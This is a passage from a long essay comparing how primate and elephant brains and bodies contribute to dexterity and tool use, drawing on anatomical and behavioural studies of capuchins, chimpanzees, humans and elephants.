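The neuron counts make it less likely that humans have a large brain part that apes lack. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, describes our brain as an enlarged version of the usual primate design. The prefrontal region, which people often credit with human planning, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016). That is about 1.3 billion neurons in a human and about half as many in a chimpanzee. This fits Christiano's view that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in scale. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's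 view that better algorithms mattered, because two brains with the same number of neurons could process information very differently.

### From motor cortex to fingers

Motor cortex sends signals down the spinal cord to motor neurons, which make muscles contract. Many of these signals first pass through other spinal neurons, which often activate several muscles together. This works well for closing a whole hand around a branch but makes it harder to move one finger while the others stay still.

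In some primates, part of the pathway skips these intermediate neurons and runs straight from the cortex to the motor neurons of the hand. *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2020) links the extent of these direct connections to how independently an animal can move its fingers. The connections take time to mature. Rhesus macaques begin to use their fingers independently at two to four months at the earliest, and need at least another four months to do it as adults do.

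Bortoff and Strick (1993) found that direct connections from cortex to spinal cord are much denser in capuchins than in squirrel monkeys, which usually close all their fingers together. Bretas, Freitas-Ferreira and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *Comparative anatomy of the Sapajus sp. (bearded capuchin) hand* and count the abundance of these pathways among the features that make the capuchin's tool use possible.

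These connections are hard to classify as either brain or body. They belong to the nervous system, but they are wired to particular muscles, so they are also a physical form of the priors that the match explanation relies on. A brain with excellent wiring for ten fingers might benefit little from it in a body without fingers.

Humans and chimpanzees also share a knob-shaped fold in motor cortex that controls the hand. All the great apes have this fold, but gibbons and monkeys do not. Hopkins, Taglialatela and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Representation of Lateralized Grasping in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, tested its function by scanning four chimpanzees that had just been reaching for and grasping objects with one hand. The fold on the opposite side of the brain from that hand had been especially active, as it is in humans. The chimpanzees moved their whole forearms, so the scans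 could not separate finger control from reaching.

If chimpanzees have the same specialised hand area, its presence alone cannot explain why humans do so much more with their hands. Skilled tool use also does not require the fold, since capuchins use tools skilfully without it.

### Human and chimpanzee hands

The human thumb is unusually long relative to the fingers, and the muscles at its base are stronger and bulkier than a chimpanzee's. Both species can turn the thumb to face the fingers, a movement called opposition. But Bretas and colleagues describe the thumbs of great apes as generally small and weak, which limits how well the apes can handle objects.

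The difference matters most in a precision grip. A person threading a needle holds it between the pad of the thumb and the pad of a fingertip, and can roll it slightly without letting go. A chimpanzee's short thumb does not easily meet the tips of its long fingers, so it often holds small objects against the side of the index finger. This grip works for picking up a nut but gives less control over a needle.

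The muscles differ in smaller ways. One of the short muscles that bend the human thumb has two parts, and anatomists have found the deeper part in only 3 of 12 chimpanzees. Bretas and colleagues report that some anatomists link this deeper part to true opposition. But it is probably not essential, because if it were, most chimpanzees would not have opposable thumbs.

People can also cup the palm by bringing the little-finger side of the hand towards the thumb, which helps them keep hold of a stone or a hammer handle. Chimpanzees can do this much less. The joint at the base of the little finger may have been important in human evolution. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) cites a biomechanical analysis of this joint in *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early relative of humans, which suggests that the species probably could not make stone tools.

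A chimpanzee also needs its hands to move around. Its long, curved fingers hook over branches, and on the ground it walks on the backs of its bent fingers, so its hands and wrists have to stay stiff while supporting much of its weight. A longer thumb and a more flexible palm might help it grip a hammer but make it worse at climbing or walking. Humans largely avoid this trade-off because they walk on two legs.

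Body design probably explains part of why humans are better than other animals at tasks like knapping stone, which needs a grip that is both strong and precise. It is less clear how much a clever animal could do with a worse hand.

### Capuchins and the missing thumb movement

Capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America, are the most informative case. *Comparative Anatomical Analyses of the Forearm Muscles of Cebus libidinosus* (Aversi-Ferreira, Maior and colleagues, 2011) describes how they use stones to open nuts, sticks to push food out of pipes and twigs to fish for termites. Yet nobody has reported a capuchin pressing the pad of its thumb against the pad of its index finger.

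Researchers disagree about how far the capuchin thumb can move and what to call the movement. The anatomist John Napier called the thumb "pseudo-opposable". Christel and Fragaszy, who studied how capuchins grasp things, preferred "lateralized opposition", because the monkeys can hold an object firmly between the thumb and the side of the index finger. Aversi-Ferreira, Maior and colleagues (2014) dissected eight capuchins and rejected both terms. In *Anatomical Analysis of Thumb Opponency Movement in the Capuchin Monkey (Sapajus sp)*, they call the movement a "lateral pinch", similar to the way a person holds a key.

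Their argument is mostly about the wrist bone that supports the thumb. It meets the plane of the palm at about 80 degrees in humans and 110 degrees in capuchins, which leaves the capuchin's thumb almost in line with its fingers. When the capuchin's thumb muscles contract, they pull the thumb against the side of the index finger instead of turning it to face the other fingertips. The muscle that rotates a human thumb also attaches at a different place in capuchins and mostly bends the thumb.

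Another anatomist, Rose, had reported that the base of the capuchin thumb does rotate. The dissection team replies that someone who moves the bone by hand may only be stretching the soft tissue around it, and that the rotation may not help with opposition anyway. This is a fair point, but the team did not examine the ligaments, which also affect how far a joint can turn, so we still don't know how much a living capuchin's thumb rotates. The rest of the dispute is mostly about terminology, since both sides agree that capuchins grip small things with the side of the finger.

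Bretas and colleagues conclude that capuchin tool use depends more on high cognitive ability than on a versatile hand. They compared the hand muscles of capuchins with those of other primates and found the closest match in baboons, which are not known for using tools.

This result is less impressive for the thumb than for the hand as a whole. Baboon thumb muscles score 0.153 and human ones 0.195, a small gap. The score depends on how many muscles there are, where they attach, and which nerves and arteries supply them, so a different artery adds to the score even if it does not affect grip. The score does not measure strength or range of movement.

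Other parts of the capuchin arm look better suited to tools. Aversi-Ferreira and colleagues' 2011 study used a similar score for the deep forearm muscles, which include those that bend the fingers and thumb. Chimpanzees differed from capuchins by only 0.020, humans by 0.167 and baboons by 0.417. Capuchins also have fairly long thumbs for their hands. So capuchins differ from baboons in the muscles that work the hand, not only in the brain.

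Capuchins show that skilled tool use is possible without true thumb opposition. Baboons suggest that opposition is not enough to produce it, since Napier classified their thumbs as fully opposable. Marmosets have much the same thumb joint as capuchins, but Napier put them in a lower group for manipulation. The brain, including its connections to the hand, is a likely reason for these differences, though diet and habits could also contribute.

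A capuchin's brain seems to find grips that work with the hand it has. For example, when a capuchin's thumb cannot hold an object in place, the animal can fold its palm and fingers around the object. This compensation helps with tasks that can be done in several ways, such as cracking a nut, but it might help very little with threading a needle.

### The order in which primates learn to use their hands

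If dexterity depended mostly on the details of each species' hand, one might expect different primates to learn manual skills in different orders. Heldstab and colleagues found that they hardly do. Over more than seven years, they repeatedly watched 128 captive animals from 36 species handle food. The skills appeared in this order:

1. Grasping with one hand, with all the fingers moving together.
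2. Using both hands in the same way at the same time.
3. Using the two hands in different ways.
4. Moving the fingers of one hand independently.
5. Using both hands with independent fingers.
6. Handling several objects at once, which tool use requires.

The researchers tested whether the skills were cumulative, meaning that an animal acquires a harder skill only after all the easier ones. This held exactly for 35 of the 36 species and for 82% of the individual animals. Not every species acquires all the skills. The order in which young animals acquire them closely matches how adults of different species rank, and the skills that appear last are also the ones that the fewest species have.

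Larger-brained species reached their adult level of skill later, and brain size accounted for about 43% of the variation between species in the age at which they reached it. They were older when they began, perhaps because their brains are less mature at birth, but they moved from one skill to the next no more slowly than smaller-brained species.

This pattern somewhat supports the idea that primates share a system of hand control and develop it to different degrees. It is less relevant to whether a brain could learn to control a body without hands, because all 36 species have hands with the same basic plan. Part of the order is unsurprising, since an animal has to grasp one object before it can combine two. The animals also all lived in captivity, where they may have needed difficult techniques less than in the wild.

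Only the silvery gibbon did not follow the order. Gibbons swing from branch to branch using their long hands as hooks, and their thumbs are poorly placed for handling things. Both gibbon species in the study had simpler manual skills than their brain size would predict. Heldstab and colleagues think their hands explain this, which makes gibbons a useful contrast to capuchins.

### Thumb length and brain size

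Baker and colleagues tested whether primate species with larger brains have longer thumbs for the length of their index fingers. They measured the bone at the base of the thumb and the matching bone of the index finger in 95 living and fossil species. Related species resemble each other through shared ancestry, so the researchers used family trees to avoid treating each species as independent evidence.

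Their main model has roughly this form, where a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data:

log(thumb) = a + b × log(finger) + c × log(brain)

They estimated c at between 0.11 and 0.13, so a species with twice the brain mass of another and the same finger length will, on average, have a thumb 8 or 9% longer. The link is a little weaker when humans and their extinct relatives are excluded, but it is still present, so our own lineage alone does not explain it.

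Five of the six species in the human lineage, including our own, had longer thumbs than expected from their fingers alone. When the model also included brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba*, which had a long thumb and a small brain, still stood out. A species stands out only if fewer than 5% of the model's predictions reach its real thumb length, so the others could still have somewhat longer thumbs than the general primate pattern implies.

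The 28 living species known to use tools did not have longer thumbs than the rest, even before the researchers adjusted for brain size. Thumb length seems to be related to handling things in general, such as picking food apart. In another test, on 41 species, longer thumbs were associated with a larger space in which the thumb and index finger could move a small object.

Baker and colleagues also compared parts of the brain in 49 primate species. Species with longer thumbs tended to have a larger neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, but not a larger cerebellum. The team had expected both, since the cerebellum helps to control fine movements. In elephants, by contrast, nearly all the extra neurons are in the cerebellum. Perhaps brains can meet the demands of a dexterous limb in more than one way, but comparing the volume of a brain region in 49 primate species with the neurons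 of one elephant can't establish that.

### What the correlation leaves open

The link between thumbs and brains is good evidence that they evolved together, because it appears across the primates even after allowing for shared ancestry. But it could have come about in several ways. Better hands may have made larger brains more useful, as Shulman suggested when discussing elephants, or larger brains may have made better hands more useful. A third factor, such as a diet of foods that are hard to extract, could also have favoured both.

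Even if we knew which came first, we wouldn't know how much each contributes to what an animal can do now. Suppose three imaginary species have brains of size 1, 2 and 3, thumbs of length 1, 2 and 3, and skill scores of 10, 20 and 30. The four rules below all predict these scores exactly. Their predictions differ only for species whose brain and thumb numbers don't match.

| Rule for skill | Brain 3, thumb 1 | Brain 1, thumb 3 |
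|---|---|---|
| 10 × brain | 30 | 10 |
| 10 × thumb | 10 | 30 |
| 5 × brain + 5 × thumb | 20 | 20 |
| 10 × whichever is smaller | 10 | 10 |

The exceptions are therefore more informative than the overall trend. *Australopithecus sediba* comes closest to combining a small brain with a long thumb, but it is extinct, and biomechanical models suggest that its thumb, despite its length, worked less efficiently than those of later humans. Capuchins and gibbons are closer to the opposite case, a capable brain with an awkward thumb. A gibbon's hand seems to limit what it can do, but capuchins can still use tools, so the effect of a better brain may depend on whether the hand is good enough for the task.

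## Humans and chimpanzees on the same physical tasks

Chimpanzee hands are good enough for many of the tasks people do with theirs, so researchers can give both species the same task and compare the results. Because differences between their bodies also affect the results, these comparisons are most useful when both bodies suit the task about equally well, or when one species does much better or worse than we would expect from its body.

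### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children from a German city. The chimpanzees lived in two African sanctuaries and were between 3 and 21 years old, averaging 10. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged 6. The children were all within two months of two and a half years old. None of the participants had seen the tests before.

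In most of the tests, an experimenter sat behind a table and faced the participant through a window or a mesh panel. She might hide a reward and let the participant guess where it was by putting a finger through a hole. Ten tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while its container moved. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant took three to five hours to complete all the tests, over several days.

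| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging which tools will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

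The stick test comes closest to a body-operation task. Each participant had one chance to use a stick to rake in a reward that was out of reach. About three-quarters of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with fewer than a quarter of the children. The children were better at judging which tools would work, so knowing what a tool does is evidently a different ability from being able to use it. The chimpanzees most likely did better because they were older. Most of them had been using their arms for years, while the children had been walking for only about a year.

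The physical tests may also hide some differences in understanding. Most of them allowed a participant to succeed by guessing, which pushes scores together. If someone knows the answer a fraction k of the time and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, their score is

s = k + (1 − k) × g

In a test with two options, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.5. A score of 71% then means knowing the answer 42% of the time, and a score of 61% means knowing it 22% of the time, so a 10-point gap in scores reflects a 20-point gap in knowledge. Guessing could help in 90% of the physical tests but only a third of the social ones, so it narrows the physical gap more and makes the social gap look larger by comparison. But guessing can't account for most of the social gap, because the children succeeded more than eight times as often as the chimpanzees at copying a demonstrated solution, which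 left little room for luck.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Herrmann and colleagues designed the tests to compare two hypotheses about human intelligence. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin on physical and social tests. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to learn everything else their group knows. It predicts that at some age children will be no better than apes at physical problems but already well ahead on social ones. It also implies that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

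The results fit the cultural hypothesis, but the children's age makes them less decisive. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children's physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tests therefore partly reflects that choice, and older children would presumably have won. The early social lead still needs explaining. Children may have special social skills, or they may have a generally better brain and have spent most of their waking lives practising social skills with adults. The children in the study had already been using language for about a year.

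The apes' rearing also complicates the comparison. Sanctuary apes are mostly orphans, so many missed years of watching their mothers find and process food. The experimenters were human, which might have helped the children, and each child had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, so fear of the experimenters is an unlikely explanation for the results. The years they missed with their mothers could still have affected their performance.

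Herrmann and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to their own hypothesis, that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did better on the three causal tests that did not involve using a tool, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. This ability could also help with unfamiliar machines, because friction, weight and tension are hidden causes. The test battery hardly measures this, since only one of its sixteen tests involved much handling.

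### Learning to crack nuts

Wild chimpanzees grow up among skilled tool users, so studying them avoids some of the problems with studying sanctuary apes. *Learning curves and teaching when acquiring nut-cracking in humans and chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bombjaková and colleagues, 2019) compares chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire with Mbendjele foragers in the Republic of Congo. Both groups open *Panda* nuts, which are among the hardest in Africa and hold three or four kernels in separate chambers.

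Chimpanzees and the Mbendjele open the nuts in different ways. A chimpanzee balances the nut on a root and pounds it with a stone that usually weighs 3 to 9 kilograms. The Mbendjele hold a bushknife on the ground with a foot, with its blade pointing up. They press the nut against the blade with one hand and hit the nut with a light wooden hammer until the edge cuts a chamber open. This method leaves almost every kernel whole.

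| | Taï chimpanzees | Mbendjele |
|---|---|---|
| Age on reaching the adult rate of cracking | about 10 | about 40 |
| Adult rate, nuts per minute | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Chance that an adult's hit cracks the nut | 9% | 6% |

The adult figures are estimates from a statistical model of about 80 individuals. Neither difference between the species is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the adults were equally good. For nuts per minute, the data are compatible with people being slightly slower than chimpanzees or about twice as fast.

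The difference in learning is clearer, and it surprised the researchers. Chimpanzees reach the adult rate earlier than people do, and their faster childhood doesn't fully explain this. Taï chimpanzees first give birth at about 13.75 years, and the researchers used 18.5 years for the Mbendjele. Chimpanzees reach the adult rate at about 0.7 times their age at first birth, while people reach it at more than twice theirs.

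The team observed the Mbendjele over a few months in 2014, so the human curve combines people of different ages, and "about 40 years" is not how long one person needs to learn the technique. The older adults' ages are also estimates. Many of the younger people had hardly practised. Each family normally had one bushknife and one axe, mothers were reluctant to lend them while foraging, and children rarely followed their mothers into the forest, so the researchers had to bring nuts back to camp to see enough children try. Some people also choose to specialise in other skills. One 25-year-old mother with little experience dropped nuts 107 times while opening her first 88 of the season, and handled them about as nervously as learners aged 12 to 15.

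She had reason to be nervous, because a nut that slips can bring the fingers down on the blade. The researchers saw learners cut themselves about 21 times. Children who are afraid of this hold the nut loosely or hit it gently, which makes it harder to crack. Chimpanzees can take their hand away before they strike.

Boesch and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may also control their arms well at an earlier age because a mistake high in a tree can kill them. That is possible, but the humans and chimpanzees had such unequal practice and used such different techniques that the study gives little reason to think a chimpanzee's brain is better at learning to use a hammer. The study does count against the idea that human brains learn every manual skill faster, whatever the conditions.

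Teaching happened in both species. Chimpanzee mothers left hammers and nuts for their young, and occasionally repositioned a nut or demonstrated the technique. The researchers recorded help about every 10 minutes among the chimpanzees and every 20 minutes among the Mbendjele. Human help was more varied, and came from fathers, cousins and more distant relatives as well as mothers. People also pointed, explained in words and moved a learner's body into position. None of this help had a measurable immediate effect on how well learners in either species cracked nuts. Knowing the right movement may be of little use until a learner has practised enough to perform it.

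Researchers still dispute how much young chimpanzees depend on watching others. Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, point out that very few experiments have tested whether chimpanzees could work out nut-cracking on their own. If they couldn't, culture would explain part of their skill, as it does part of ours.

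Humans may have a larger advantage in the number of techniques they can learn. Boesch and colleagues note that the Mbendjele use the bushknife for dozens of purposes, while chimpanzees have few tools with several uses. A Mbendjele child has much more to learn than nut-cracking, and comparing how quickly humans and chimpanzees learn that one technique does not measure the rest.

### Fishing for termites

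Termite fishing requires finer control than pounding. A chimpanzee pushes a plant stem into a termite nest, waits for the soldiers to bite it, and draws it out carefully enough to keep them on. Osuna‐Mascaró, Ortiz and colleagues analysed 17 short videos of seven wild females in the Republic of Congo, frame by frame (*Dexterity and technique in termite fishing by chimpanzees*, 2020). The females got the stem into the nest on 378 of 440 attempts and ate termites after 338 of them. They inserted it 7 to 14 times a minute. When an attempt failed, they nearly always repaired the stem, usually by straightening the frayed fibres at its tip.

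The chimpanzees ate the termites in three ways. Sometimes they put the stem straight to their mouths or wiped the termites off with the free hand. In about 40% of cases, they pulled the stem out through the other hand, which stayed still near the hole and collected the termites as the stem slid past. This sliding technique requires the two hands to do different things at once, but it lets a chimpanzee push the stem back in while she eats. The female who used it most often also inserted the stem most often, though seven animals are too few to show that the technique was the reason.

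Hand shape seems to affect the grip more than the result. In about 60% of one-handed insertions where the grip was visible, the females held the stem between the index and middle fingers, without the thumb, and in about a quarter they used the thumb and index finger. As with capuchins, the brain seems to have settled on grips that suit the hand.

Chimpanzees move objects around within their fingers in fewer ways than people do, and they have fewer of the touch sensors called Meissner's corpuscles in a given area of skin. Neither difference matters much for sliding a stem in and out of a hole, but both would probably matter for turning a screw. Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues showed how well chimpanzees can fish for termites, but they did not test whether people are better at it.

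### Kanzi's stone flakes

Knapping is a skill that chimpanzees lack, and the best-known attempt to teach it to an ape involved Kanzi, a bonobo who had already learned to communicate with symbols. (Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are.) In the early 1990s, the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick and the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh gave him a reason to make a blade by putting food in a box and tying it shut with cord. Toth showed Kanzi how to strike a flake from a stone and cut the cord with it.

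Kanzi learned to make usable flakes, but most were small, and his blows were weaker and less well placed than those of the early toolmakers at Gona, Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years ago. Without being shown how, he then began throwing the stone onto a hard floor and picking a sharp piece from the fragments.

Kanzi's wrists and hands may explain his limited skill at knapping. A human knapper bends the wrist back and snaps it forward just before the hammer lands, which adds speed. African apes can't bend their wrists back as far, and their long fingers and short thumbs make it awkward to hold a stone firmly while leaving its edge exposed. The throwing technique Kanzi invented avoids these problems, which suggests that his hands limited his knapping.

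But a skilled knapper also has to choose where to hit. A flake comes off cleanly only if the blow lands near an edge with a sharp enough angle, and each flake changes the angles available for the next. Kanzi often struck edges that were too blunt. He may have been unable to plan a series of blows, or he may simply have had no need to, since any sharp fragment would cut the cord.

Boesch and colleagues describe adze makers in New Guinea who still made much shorter blades than their teachers after at least five years, and bead makers in India who needed seven to ten years to produce high-quality work. These people had human wrists and brains and learned among experts, so Kanzi's lack of practice in a community of knappers may explain much of the gap. To separate the other causes, researchers could give untrained people the same box and stones, with braces that limit their wrists to a bonobo's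 range. If they still chose better edges than Kanzi but hit them too weakly, limits in his planning and his wrist would each explain a different part of his difficulty.

### Throwing

Throwing shows more clearly how the body can limit performance on a task. Neil Roach and colleagues filmed experienced throwers with and without braces that restricted the shoulder, and found that people threw more slowly with the braces on. They concluded that when a person cocks the arm back, the tendons and ligaments around the shoulder stretch and store energy, then release it as the arm whips forward. The position of the human shoulder, the flexible waist and the shape of the upper arm bone all help.

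Chimpanzees throw too, but Roach puts an adult male's throwing speed at about 20 miles per hour, roughly a third of a good 12-year-old baseball pitcher's. A male chimpanzee is much stronger than a 12-year-old, so lack of muscle can't explain the difference. The braces also approximate one of the missing comparisons in the brain-by-body table, since they pair a human brain with a somewhat less human shoulder. The throwers had little time to adapt to the braces, though, and might have regained some speed with practice.

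A fast arm also makes accuracy harder. If the direction of the hand is changing by 1,000 degrees per second at release, letting go a thousandth of a second late changes the aim by 1 degree, and the ball misses by about 17 centimetres at 10 metres. A chimpanzee with a human shoulder would still need a brain that could time the release precisely enough to hit a target.

William Hopkins and colleagues compared brain scans of captive chimpanzees that reliably threw things with scans of others that did not. The throwers had proportionally more white matter, the tissue that carries signals between brain regions, in the hand area of motor cortex and in the chimpanzee counterpart of Broca's area, which is involved in human speech. The difference was larger on the side opposite the throwing hand. The throwers also did better on communication tests.

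These results suggest that learning to throw depends on control as well as anatomy, but years of throwing could have caused the brain differences. The results also compare chimpanzees only with each other, and their shoulders are all much alike, so they can't show how much of the human advantage in throwing comes from the brain. The shoulder is probably the main reason humans throw faster. Their greater accuracy more likely depends on both better control and a great deal of practice.

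### Where chimpanzees are ahead

Matthew O'Neill and colleagues estimated that a chimpanzee muscle produces roughly a third more force and power than a human muscle of the same size. They measured individual muscle fibres and used the results in a computer model of whole muscles. Their estimate is much smaller than the advantage in popular accounts, which have long described chimpanzees as several times stronger than people. The difference arises mainly because about two-thirds of chimpanzee muscle fibres are fast, while most human muscle has a majority of slow fibres, which tire less easily. A better controller could not fully make up for this difference in actuators.

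It also means chimpanzees can beat people at pulling and jumping without controlling their limbs any better. A fair test of control would set each animal a target it could easily reach, such as pulling a lever with a tenth of its maximum force, and measure how far it missed.

Climbing depends more on the shape of the body. Chimpanzees have long arms, hooked fingers and feet that can grasp a trunk, and they start young. But practice can narrow the gap. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues found that Twa men in Uganda, who climb trees for honey, can bend their ankles far enough to place their soles against the trunk, much as chimpanzees do. Neighbouring farmers who rarely climb can't bend their ankles as far and have shorter calf muscle fibres. A lifetime of climbing therefore seems to change the body, but it doesn't produce a grasping foot, and chimpanzees still climb much better than any human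 group.

In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home. For nine months they raised her in a similar way to their son Donald, who was ten months old at the start, and tested the two regularly. Gua was stronger and more agile, and she learned to eat with a spoon and drink from a glass before Donald did, but Donald was better at imitating.

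Gua's early lead is weak evidence about final skill, because chimpanzees and humans develop at different rates. A young chimpanzee has to cling to its mother almost from birth and can move about independently long before a human child can. Raising Gua in the same home as the boy couldn't remove that difference. The comparison suggests that human upbringing isn't enough to give a child an early advantage in handling things. But the Kelloggs studied only one chimpanzee and one boy, so we can't tell how typical either was.

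### Macaques and students on scaled boards

Differences in hand size make it hard to give two primate species the same manual test. For *Distinction between hand dominance and hand preference in primates*, Chatagny, Badoud and colleagues (2013) therefore built each board in two sizes, for eight long-tailed macaques and 20 students. The main board has 50 narrow slots, half upright and half sideways. Participants need a precision grip to pick a small object out of each slot, and they also have to turn the wrist for the sideways ones.

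All the macaques were new to the tasks and trained for several weeks. The students had a single session of 60 to 90 minutes. The macaques took out food pellets and ate them, while the students took out metal bolts and had to put each one into a box.

The scaling was only approximate. The macaques' slots were 7 millimetres wide for a 4-millimetre pellet, or 1.75 times its width. The students' slots were 22 millimetres wide for an 18-millimetre bolt, or about 1.2 times its width. If the students took longer, a tighter fit, a longer distance to move each object or less practice could explain it, so raw times would not show which species had better control.

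The study's own question was whether primates prefer the hand that works best. No macaque preferred the same hand on all four of its tasks, and the macaques' preferences often changed with practice. The students' preferences were much more consistent, but seven of the ten right-handers performed about equally well with either hand, so a strong preference for one hand is poor evidence of better control of that hand.

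A macaque can learn to take pellets one after another out of the narrow slots in the boards, so the precision grip needs neither a human brain nor an ape's. If human brains are better at controlling hands, the advantage probably lies more in learning new movements or combining them than in pinching small objects.

### A larger capacity or one special ability?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans differ from other primates because human brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time, not because of any single ability. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi describes this as a difference in overall capacity rather than "one little piece".

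They predict that other primates will have some success at abilities thought to be uniquely human, that humans will do better on simple tests of learning and memory, and that a modest increase in capacity will sometimes make a new kind of behaviour possible.

The prediction about simple tests has good support. When learning to find the object that differs from two others, chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and children aged three to five needed about 203. Baboons could reliably repeat a sequence of three or four locations, while people could repeat six. The gap isn't always large. After a year of practice at remembering the positions of numbers flashed on a screen, chimpanzees did about as well as people with five numbers and somewhat worse with six.

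The argument about new kinds of behaviour starts from the fact that a learner with too little memory cannot detect some patterns. For example, the repetition of AB first shows in ABAB, so someone who can hold only three items will never see it, however many examples they get. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a model that searches for the shortest rule that could produce a sequence. For very short sequences, the rule is no shorter than the sequence itself, so it has no advantage over memorising the sequence. The model began to find shorter rules once it could use more than four or five items.

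They also cite a theorem that a computer can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states if its memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input. This rules out unlimited nesting. The theorem is weaker support for their view because it concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer. It doesn't follow that a brain with somewhat more memory than a chimpanzee's will cross a similar threshold.

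Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss movement only briefly, but their argument suggests that capacity should matter little for one short, familiar movement and more for a long series in which each step depends on earlier ones. They point out that animals usually use one object directly on another and rarely use a tool to make a second tool. Cracking a nut involves three objects but doesn't require using one tool to make another, so chimpanzees' skill at it fits their argument. Making an axe with a handle should be much harder for chimpanzees, even if the individual movements are easy. Larger capacity should also help someone learn to coordinate many unfamiliar controls, at least until practice makes the movements automatic.

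However, if humans learn faster in general, they should also learn nut-cracking faster than chimpanzees under equal conditions. The Mbendjele didn't, but their conditions were far from equal, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. Some human advantages need a different explanation. Throwing, for example, depends on the anatomy of the human shoulder, which an ape would lack even with a better memory.

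Theories based on one special ability have trouble explaining the variety of things people can do. An instinct for grammar doesn't obviously help anyone play the violin, and reading other people's intentions doesn't explain why children find the odd object so quickly. Researchers also disagree about which ability is the crucial one. The cultural hypothesis is stronger than most, because a child who learns well from others can pick up almost any skill. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that culture matters but think capacity explains why children can learn so much from it. They argue that watching someone else is harder than experimenting alone, because the learner has to keep up with the other person.

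Herrmann and colleagues' tests of toddlers are a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi, who cite the claim that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, when greater capacity allows more complex ideas. The children tested were two and a half. They did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tests overall, as the claim would predict, but they were far better at copying a solution, with 86% success against the chimpanzees' 10%. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that copying takes unusually large capacity. To make that convincing, someone would need to measure how much information each test requires before seeing which species does better. Otherwise it would be too easy to decide that whatever humans are good at must need a lot of capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

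A useful experiment would teach chimpanzees and children a series of actions on a simple device, such as a set of levers that both can move easily, and then increase the number of steps. If only capacity matters, the children's lead should grow with the number of steps whether they learn by watching or by trial and error. If children have a special gift for social learning, their lead should be much larger when someone shows them what to do. In a puzzle-box study that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one or two stages from others, but only children aged three to four learned the third. Without a matching group that learned alone, this result could support either view.

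The table gives the likeliest cause for each result, though several of these judgements rest on small or unequal comparisons.

| Task | Who leads | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raking in a reward with a stick | Chimpanzees, against toddlers | Age and practice |
| Judging which tools will work | Toddlers | Brain, perhaps a better grasp of hidden causes |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | Toddlers | Brain, helped by practice with adults |
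| Learning to crack *Panda* nuts | Chimpanzees | More practice and a safer technique |
| Cracking *Panda* nuts as an adult | No clear leader | Different tools with similar results |
| Termite fishing | Unknown | No matched human group |
| Stone flaking | Humans | Wrist and hand, planning and practice together |
| Throwing fast | Humans | Body, mainly the shoulder |
| Throwing accurately | Probably humans | Control and practice |
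| Pulling and jumping, for their size | Chimpanzees | Body, mainly faster muscle |
| Climbing trees | Chimpanzees | Body, with practice narrowing the gap |
| Moving about in infancy | Chimpanzees | Earlier physical development |
| Using tools to make other tools | Humans | Brain and culture |

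## Elephants: the trunk, its control and its uses

An elephant has a dexterous trunk and a brain with about three times as many neurons as a human's, yet elephants don't knap stone, build machines or use one tool to make another. So a good gripping organ and a large brain aren't enough, even together, to produce the human range of skills. However, the elephant's brain may be large in the wrong places, and its trunk may be a poor substitute for two hands.

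The trunk is also relevant to Chollet's octopus. Like an octopus's arm, it has no bones and can bend almost anywhere, so it shows how a mammal's brain controls that kind of limb.

### A limb without bones

The trunk forms before birth, when a very long nose fuses with the upper lip. Its muscles have no skeleton to pull on, so they work against each other. Biologists call such an organ a muscular hydrostat, and tongues are another example.

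A muscular hydrostat can lengthen because squeezing muscle hardly changes its volume. Radial muscles run across the trunk, around the nostrils. When they contract, the trunk gets thinner and therefore longer. A cylinder of radius r and length L has a volume of πr²L, so if it becomes 10% thinner and keeps the same volume, it becomes 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as long. Longitudinal muscles run along the trunk and shorten it. To bend the trunk, an elephant contracts the longitudinal muscles on one side while the radial muscles stop the whole trunk from shortening.

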